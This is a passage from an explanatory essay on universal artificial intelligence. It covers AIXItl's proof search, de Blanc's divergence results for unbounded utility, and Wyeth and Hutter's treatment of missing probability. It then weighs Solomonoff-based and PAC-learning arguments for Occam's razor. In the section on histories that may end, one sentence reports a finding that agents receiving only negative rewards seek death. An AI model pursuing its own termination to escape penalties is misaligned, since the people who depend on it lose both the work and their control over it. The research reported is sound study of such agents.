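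1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl generates all strings of P bits and checks which of them are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its expected reward.
2. It keeps the programs covered by these proofs, and discards any that are longer than L bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for t steps. A program that does not finish gets an estimate of 0.
4. It takes the action from the program with the highest estimate.

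Without a proof that its estimates are never too high, a useless program could be selected every time by printing a huge estimate. The true expected reward is incomputable, but a program can approximate it from below. If it runs such an approximation for a fixed number of steps and outputs the result, its estimate is provably never too high.

The computing time per cycle is of order $t\cdot 2^L$. With L at 40 and t at 1,000, this is about $10^{15}$ steps, or 13 days per action at a billion steps per second. The initial search for proofs takes on the order of $P^2\cdot 2^P$ steps. This search usually takes far longer than a cycle, because a proof about a program has to describe the program and so needs many more bits than the program itself.

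Hutter proves that, in every cycle and after every history, AIXItl's estimate of its reward is at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof. The theorem compares provable estimates, which can differ from the rewards the policies would earn. If one policy would earn 8 but has a provable estimate of only 5, and another would earn 6 and has a provable estimate of 6, AIXItl follows the second.

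Hutter acknowledges that a good policy may take too long to justify its actions, or may have no proof that is short enough. AIXItl can also switch programs in every cycle, and one program may be bad at continuing another's strategy, as when a chess player takes over someone else's game halfway through. The choice of machine is still a problem too. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) constructs a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

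### When payoffs have no upper limit

So far the rewards have been bounded. If rewards can grow without limit, an action's expected value under a mixture over all programs may be undefined.

Suppose there is one hypothesis for each length k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weight $2^{-k}$, and a certain action pays $2^{2k}$ if the hypothesis of length k is true. Each hypothesis then contributes $2^{-k}\times 2^{2k}=2^k$ to the expected payoff, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. With a cap of L bits, it is

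$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}2^k=2^{L+1}-2$$

The longest permitted hypothesis contributes $2^L$, slightly more than half of the expected payoff. With a cap of 20 bits, the expected payoff is 2,097,150, and the longest hypothesis has a probability of about one in a million. The ten longest hypotheses together contribute 99.9 percent of the payoff.

The cap makes the expected payoff finite, but the agent's choice now depends on the cap. If the alternative is a certain payoff of one million, the agent should refuse the gamble with a cap of 18 bits, where its expected payoff is 524,286, and accept it with a cap of 19, where its expected payoff is 1,048,574. The choice between two gambles may keep changing as the cap rises, without end, for example if one action pays $2^{2k}$ only when the true hypothesis has an even length and the other pays it only when the length is odd.

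| Cap in bits | Expected payoff, even lengths | Expected payoff, odd lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,364 | 682 |
| 11 | 1,364 | 2,730 |
| 12 | 5,460 | 2,730 |

The better action changes with every additional bit, so raising the cap does not bring the agent closer to any final answer.

These payoffs were chosen to outgrow the weights, but de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that the problem is general. His agent tries a new input to an unknown function and assigns a utility to the output. It gives positive weight to every computable function that fits the results so far, and a computable rule sets a minimum for each weight. If the utility function is computable, the expected utility then converges only if that function is bounded.

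The proof uses the largest output that any of the first j programs produces. As j increases, this number exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, which is also why no program can compute the busy beaver values. The weights, however, stay above some positive computable function. For infinitely many hypotheses, the utility is therefore larger than 1 divided by the weight, so each of these terms is at least 1 in absolute value and the sum cannot converge. The sum still fails to converge with a steeper penalty on length, such as $4^{-\text{length}}$, because that penalty is also computable, or with a utility that grows only with the logarithm of the output.

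In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and value whole sequences of percepts. If utility has no upper limit and meets a mild computability condition, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is always undefined. This remains true after any finite amount of data, so the agent can never use expected utility to choose between policies.

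De Blanc mentions a smaller class of hypotheses as one remedy. Capping program length makes the sum finite, but the largest payoff that L bits can describe grows faster than any computable function of L, so the choice can depend on the cap even more than it does in the table. Another option is a utility function that no program can compute. For example, a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite.

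De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function. If payoffs above 1,000 count as 1,000, the hypotheses of up to 4 bits in the first example contribute 30, and all longer ones together contribute 1,000/16, or 62.5, for a total of 92.5. Hypotheses of more than 20 bits together contribute less than 0.001, so capping the class at 20 bits barely changes the total.

The bound on utility still affects the result. With a bound of one million, the same action is worth about 2,975. However, unlike a cap on program length, a bound on utility expresses how much the agent cares about very large payoffs, which can be debated on its merits. The drawback is that an agent with a bound of 1,000 is indifferent between payoffs of one thousand and one billion.

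*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports a different argument for bounded utility, from Robert Aumann. If utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. The paper describes this as convincing against unbounded utilities, but points out that it does not rule out infinite ones. The argument fails if a long and happy life has infinite utility, because no prize is then infinitely better.

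### How to value a history that may end

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how an agent should treat the missing probability.

The usual interpretation is that the agent may die, after which it receives no more reward. In their example, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before it pays. A reward in cycle t counts $2^{-t}$ as much as its face value. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth only

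$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac23$$

because the agent reaches the reward in cycle t with probability $2^{-t}$.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Each way of distributing it over possible continuations gives a probability distribution, and they value a policy by its lowest expected utility across all these distributions. They calculate this value with the Choquet integral. In the example no reward is lower than 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, which adds 2/3 to the value of action 2. A third option is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff did for prediction.

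| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing action 1 | Value of always choosing action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The agent should avoid action 2 if the missing probability means death, and choose it under the other two treatments. If the lowest possible reward is 0, death and the worst continuation have the same value, and Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual value as a special case. With negative rewards, the two values differ again because death ends the losses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had earlier found that agents with only negative rewards seek death. Under the worst-case rule, however, an ending is never better than continuing.

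Wyeth and Hutter also allow any continuous utility function in place of the sum of rewards. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of the history determines its value to any desired accuracy. Continuity ensures that a best policy exists. Without it, there may be none. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Waiting one more cycle is then always better. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function on infinite histories is also bounded, so the divergence that de Blanc found cannot occur.

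The worst-case rule has the technical advantage that a program can approximate its values from below whenever it can approximate the utility function from below. Under the death interpretation, this generally fails if rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, but they also admit that ignorance alone does not justify the worst-case rule's pessimism. They suggest that a philosophically justified way of rescaling might be better.

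Sets of probability distributions are also useful for bounded classes. Their advocates developed them partly for cases in which the true process may lie outside the class, and Wyeth and Hutter cite recent work by Appel and Kosoy that applies them to reinforcement learning. With a time limit, an agent can discard every environment program that does not reply within t steps. This removes programs that will never reply, but also slow ones that would have replied later, and one of those may be the true environment.

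## Does any of this justify Occam's razor?

The Solomonoff prior gives short programs more weight, and AIXI uses similar weights to choose actions. Preferring simple hypotheses might be sensible just because they are easier to work with. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) distinguishes this practical version of the razor from an epistemic one, according to which preferring simpler hypotheses makes us more likely to find the truth. Several arguments for the epistemic version draw on universal prediction, but they start from quite different premises.

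### Every prior has a tail

One argument needs only the fact that probabilities add up to at most 1. Suppose someone lists infinitely many hypotheses in order of increasing complexity and gives each a positive probability. Because the sum is finite, for any positive threshold, such as one in a million, the hypotheses beyond some point in the list have a total probability below it. Every prior on such a list therefore gives little probability to sufficiently complex hypotheses.

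The average weight of a bit string must fall at least exponentially with its length. But the argument uses complexity only to order the hypotheses. If someone shuffled them, those late in the new order would have little weight for the same reason.

The argument also puts no constraint on any finite part of the list. Suppose there are $2^n$ hypotheses with descriptions of n bits. A prior could spread half its weight over lengths 1 to 10 so that each additional bit doubles the weight of a hypothesis. A 10-bit hypothesis then has a weight of about 0.00037, which is 512 times the weight of a one-bit hypothesis. The other half goes to longer hypotheses, with each length getting half the total weight of the one before. Beyond 10 bits, the weight per hypothesis falls with every bit, as it eventually must, but even 14-bit hypotheses are more probable than one-bit ones.

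The turning point could just as well be at a million bits, or at a length greater than anyone could write down in the lifetime of the universe. Such a prior gives more weight to greater complexity throughout the range that matters in practice.

One reply is that a prior can keep favouring simpler hypotheses indefinitely, but not more complex ones. At most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more, so every hypothesis is more probable than each sufficiently complex one. But this doesn't help anyone choose between two particular hypotheses, which is what people use the razor for.

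### Treating all programs alike

The counting argument does compare particular outcomes. Simple outcomes have more programs, so they are more probable if all programs are equally probable. Hutter's version of this premise, the universal self-sampling assumption, is that we are equally likely to live in any program's universe and that our location within that universe is random. He concludes that the razor is correct under this assumption, meaning that the theory it selects is the most likely to predict correctly.

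The assumption resembles one used in the doomsday argument, that each of us is equally likely to be any human observer. Hutter's version samples from all locations, whether or not they contain life, so it does not need a definition of an observer.

He defends the assumption with two arguments. The first is that if our universe is computable, nobody can refute the claim that we live in a collection of all computable universes. The second is that, before observing anything, someone who knew only that the universe is computable would have no obvious reason to favour one program over another. The first argument fails because being impossible to refute is not evidence for the assumption. The second relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. This principle gives different answers depending on whether it is applied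 to programs or to outputs, as in the example of the machine with 32 programs.

Hutter thinks that assuming the world has some structure is as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about it. Even if he is right, believing that the world has structure doesn't require giving equal probability to every program in a particular language.

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, an online essay, accepts the principle of indifference only where there is a non-arbitrary way to divide up the possibilities. Programs do not provide one, because the division depends on the programming language. A commenter replied that Solomonoff induction is an application of indifference, so the only remaining question is why our observations should come from a program at all. The author answered that this question requires thinking about the content of hypotheses about the world,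 which program length does not capture.

### Treating theories alike

The essay proposes applying indifference to high-level theories instead. A theory in this sense describes the fundamental things in the world and leaves many details open. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, puts the Earth at the centre and everything else on circular paths, but allows many different planetary orbits. Each theory gets the same probability, which is then divided among its specific hypotheses. This is a form of hierarchical Bayes, and the essay credits earlier philosophers and machine learning researchers with the idea.

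Suppose theory A contains 10 hypotheses and theory B contains 1,000, and each theory has probability 1/2, divided equally among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis in A then has probability 0.05, and each in B has probability 0.0005. If only one hypothesis in each theory fits the data, and both fit equally well, the one in A is 100 times as probable. If 100 hypotheses in B fit that well, their probabilities add up to 0.05, so the two theories are equally probable again. This calculation doesn't assume that simpler theories are more likely. B becomes less probable than A only when a smaller share of its hypotheses fits the data.

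However, the result depends on what counts as one theory. If B is really 100 theories with 10 hypotheses each, there are 101 theories, and every hypothesis has probability 1/1,010. The advantage of A's hypotheses also disappears if A and B are parts of one larger theory that treats all its hypotheses alike. The essay raises this problem with the example of Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, which could be two theories or two versions of the theory that planets move along circles. The author guesses that all reasonable divisions would still constrain our inferences a lot, but admits not having thought about it much. And if there are infinitely many theories, they cannot all have equal weight.

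Another commenter pointed out that one can design a universal machine whose programs consist of initial conditions and causal laws. Short programs on this machine correspond to simple causal hypotheses, and the same should be possible for other views of what the world is made of. The essay also allows that the best method might be Solomonoff induction in a suitable language. Choosing among these views of the world then replaces choosing the machine. This may be progress, because people can give reasons for thinking that the world consists of particles or fields, although reasons based on observation already depend on some prior.

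### Whether reliability needs simplicity

One can also judge a prior by how well it predicts. Sterkenburg reconstructs an argument of this kind, which he finds suggested in many writings, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Solomonoff predictors favour continuations that make the data more compressible, which is a preference for simplicity. They are also reliable, because their predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 whenever the data come from a process whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to lead to the truth.

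But any mixture with positive weights converges in the same way, because the regret bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits for a process with weight $w$ does not depend on complexity. Suppose one process has a complexity of 10 bits and another 1,000 bits. With weights of $2^{-K}$, their regret bounds are 10 and 1,000 bits. If we swap the weights, the bounds become 1,000 and 10 bits, and the predictor still converges to whichever process is true.

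Sterkenburg calls lower semicomputable processes "effective". Solomonoff predictors are exactly the mixtures over all effective processes with effective weights, so he restates the argument without mentioning simplicity, as the claim that predictors that assume an effective process are reliable if the process is effective. He notes that this conclusion is already built into the assumption.

Sterkenburg considers whether effectiveness is itself a kind of simplicity. Any finite string is simple on some machine, so in his view this notion of simplicity makes sense only for infinite sequences. An infinite sequence is compressible if some effective hypothesis keeps fitting it, so assuming compressibility is just assuming effectiveness again. Every assumption is a preference for simplicity in the weak sense that it rules out some possibilities. Even if effectiveness deserved to be called simplicity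 more than other assumptions do, it would not explain the convergence, which holds for any countable model class. This is why he attributes the convergence to dominance instead of simplicity in his 2026 chapter.

The earlier paper suggests that effectiveness is more promising as a limit on our methods than as a limit on nature. We have little reason to think the world contains only computable processes, but any prediction method people can design must be computable in some sense. If all possible methods are effective, a Solomonoff predictor eventually does as well as any of them. The 2026 chapter compares this idea to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that induction succeeds if any method does.

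By then Sterkenburg is less hopeful about this defence, because M's predictions are not lower semicomputable, so M may not count as a possible method. Even if the defence worked, it would support including every method in the mixture, not preferring the simple ones.

### How much the weights matter before convergence

I think the best answer to Sterkenburg is that convergence concerns only the long run. The weights determine how much a predictor may lose before it converges, and a preference for simplicity has an advantage during that period.

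We can see this by comparing two priors. The first is the prior described above, which prefers complex hypotheses up to 10 bits. The second divides the same half of its weight equally among the ten lengths, then equally among the hypotheses of each length. The table shows the limit on the extra loss, $\log_2(1/w)$, if a hypothesis of a given length is true.

| Length in bits | Number of hypotheses | Limit if the prior prefers complexity | Limit if the prior prefers simplicity |
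|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20.4 bits | 5.3 bits |
| 5 | 32 | 16.4 bits | 9.3 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11.4 bits | 14.3 bits |

Preferring simplicity lowers the limit by about 15 bits if a one-bit hypothesis is true, and raises it by only about 3 bits if a 10-bit hypothesis is true. If the turning point were a million bits instead of 10, preferring simplicity would lower the limit by almost two million bits for a one-bit hypothesis and raise it by fewer than 20 for a million-bit one. This calculation does not assume that the world is simple. The reduction is larger than the increase because there are so few short descriptions that giving them extra weight takes little from the others.

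The weights $2^{-K}$ extend the advantage to every pattern that a short program can describe. A prior can do much better than these weights only if it is itself complex, as the comparison between M and other computable mixtures showed. For example, a prior that gives a weight of $2^{-10}$ to a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits needs a description of about 990 bits, up to a constant.

This supports the practical version of the razor. It gives a reason to prepare for the possibility that a simple hypothesis is true, but no evidence that one is. It also depends on the language, because we could give extra weight to any other two hypotheses, instead of the two one-bit ones, with no greater loss.

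### One program or all of them

These guarantees hold for a weighted average of all hypotheses, whereas the razor is usually a rule for choosing one. Hutter states the razor as "take the simplest theory consistent with the observations". He recommends combining it with the principle, attributed to Epicurus, of keeping every theory that fits the observations. Each theory is then weighted according to its length.

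Predicting with a single simplest hypothesis can be much worse than predicting with a mixture. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses, each with a 10-bit description. Under one, every bit is 0. Under each of the others, a single 1 appears among the 0s, at a different position from 1 to 1,023. They are equally simple, so choosing one requires a tie-breaking rule. If a predictor tries them in order of position and the data are all 0s, it wrongly predicts a 1 at each of the first 1,023 steps. A mixture with equal weights initially gives a 1 a probability of only 1/1,024, and its total loss is 10 bits.

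This example is artificial, since "all 0s" has an especially short program on any ordinary machine and would come first. But it shows that the number of errors from choosing one hypothesis at a time can grow exponentially with the length of the true hypothesis, while the mixture's loss grows only in proportion to that length.

Checking whether a probabilistic theory is consistent with the data is not enough, because a fair coin is consistent with any sequence. Hutter therefore adds the length of the theory to the number of bits needed to encode the data using the theory's probabilities. Suppose the fair-coin theory takes 20 bits and a program for the binary digits of π takes 200. If the data are the first N of those digits, the total is 20 + N bits for the coin and 200 bits for the program. Once N passes 180, the program has the smaller total, and someone who uses only the theory with the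 smallest total switches from giving the next digit a probability of 1/2 to being certain of it. Predictions from a mixture of the two theories change more gradually. The odds in favour of the program are 1 to 32 after 175 digits and 32 to 1 after 185.

### Occam bounds in learning theory

Learning theory has a separate argument that needs no prior. In 1987 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published a theorem under the title "Occam's Razor". It belongs to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this theory, a learner sees m examples, drawn independently from the same distribution and labelled correctly by an unknown rule f. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule whose error rate on new examples is at most ε.

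The proof counts rules. A rule with an error rate above ε fits all m examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the learner considers C rules, the chance that any bad rule fits is therefore at most

$$C\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

There are fewer than $2^{101}$ rules of at most 100 bits. With 1,000 examples and ε at 10 percent, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is about $2^{-152}$, so the chance that at least one of these rules is bad and still fits all the examples is below $2^{-50}$. If a learner finds a rule of at most 100 bits that fits all the examples, it can be almost certain that the rule's error rate is at most 10 percent.

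Finding the shortest rule that fits can take far too long, so Blumer and colleagues allowed longer ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, give their definition. An Occam algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a rule that fits the examples and has a length of at most

$$\ell(f)^c\, m^{\alpha}, \qquad c\ge 1,\quad 0\le\alpha<1$$

where ℓ(f) is the length of the true rule. Because α is less than 1, the permitted length eventually becomes small compared with the number of examples, so the rule cannot simply store all the labels. For example, if ℓ(f) is 100, c is 1 and α is 1/2, the permitted length is 1,000 bits for 100 examples and 100,000 bits for a million. For an error rate of 10 percent, the bound starts to give a guarantee at around 433,000 examples.

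### Few rules or simple rules

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, accepts the theorem but objects to using it to defend the razor. The proof works for any small set of rules, whether or not they are short. He imagines a numbered list of all possible rules and a learner that considers only the rules whose number is $m^{m^m}$ for some prime m no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such primes, so the chance that a bad rule fits is even smaller than for the short rules. But most of these rules are extremely long. For m = 7, the rule's number already has about 2.3 million bits.

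Shalizi's point holds even if these rules count as simple because a short program can calculate $7^{7^7}$ and then run the rule with that number. We can instead draw 168 rules of a million bits each at random before seeing the data. Almost certainly none of them has a short description, and the same bound applies.

He also argues that the razor concerns truth, while the theorem concerns accurate predictions. A model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one if the correct one needs too much data to fit. He thinks we need to explain why choosing the simplest theory leads to the truth better than, say, choosing the theory whose statement contains the fewest e's.

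Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a theorem to similar effect. There are finitely many different rules for inputs of a fixed length, so a learner can consider only the most complex ones. If it considers as many rules as an Occam algorithm would, the same number of examples is enough. If the original theorem supports the razor, this one supports an "Anti-Occam's Razor". Herrmann attributes the results mainly to an unstated assumption that he calls a similarity property, which ensures that some rule among those considered is close enough to the true one to fit the data.

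Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Occam algorithms do not need this assumption. The permitted length is never less than ℓ(f), so the true rule is always among those considered. That is not guaranteed for a learner restricted to other rules. For example, almost certainly none of the 168 random rules would fit 1,000 labels from an unrelated rule, so the learner would have no rule to choose, even though the bound would still hold.

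They also consider a learner that knows a minimum length for f and considers all rules at least that long. For inputs of 20 bits, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different rules, and excluding those of fewer than 100 bits leaves almost all of them. For an error rate of 10 percent and 99 percent confidence, the bound then requires about 6.9 million examples, which is more than the number of different inputs. It requires only about 700 if the learner instead knows that f has at most 100 bits. As in the table of priors, the difference arises because there are few short rules and very many long ones.

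Keinath-Esmail and Louis also make a weaker objection, that anti-Occam algorithms are ill-defined because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions and so no most complex one. In a later comment on his page, Shalizi doubts that this objection is fair, because anti-Occam algorithms seem to him well-defined once a representation is chosen, and Occam algorithms also depend on such a choice.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this dependence and argue that learning itself depends on representation. In one of their examples, a rule consists of three lists of conditions and is true if all the conditions on at least one list hold. Finding such a rule that fits the data is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours, which has no known fast method. But a fast method exists if the learner may express its answer in another form that allows more rules, so learning can be easier with a larger class.

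Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no epistemic justification for the razor. They note that Judea Pearl, whose 1978 work Blumer and colleagues built on, had already written that no "logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They call the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor "decorative prose". Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt later proved that many classes have an Occam algorithm whenever they can be learned in polynomial time. This shows that such algorithms are widely available, but not that they are better than others.

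There is still a practical reason to start with simple rules. Complexity has a lowest value, so a learner who knows nothing about f can start there and raise the limit until a rule fits. Another measure with a lowest value could serve the same purpose. Neural networks learn simple functions well and most others badly. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the networks' success leaves a question about the world, namely why the data people care about are so simple.

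### Simple classes instead of simple hypotheses

If the guarantees depend on the number of rules, simplicity may be a property of the class of rules a learner considers rather than of any single rule in it. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) defends a qualified version of the razor on this basis, arguing that a simpler class is better as a means to an end because it comes with better guarantees. Sterkenburg's 2026 sequel, subtitled *Regularization*, extends the argument to methods that trade some fit for simplicity.

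Suppose, for example, that a learner has 1,000 examples and wants 99 percent confidence. For a class of $2^{10}$ rules with equal weights, the earlier bound for classifiers allows a margin of about 8 percentage points between a rule's observed and true error rates. For a class of $2^{100}$ rules, the margin is about 19 points. If both classes contain a rule that fits equally well, the smaller class is better, regardless of how long its rules are.

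But the guarantee is relative to the class. If the best rule in the small class is wrong on 30 percent of the examples and the best in the large class on 5 percent, the bounds on their true error rates are about 38 and 24 percent, so the larger class is better. Sterkenburg concludes that prior knowledge limits how far one should favour simplicity, because a small class is useful only if there is reason to believe it contains a good rule.
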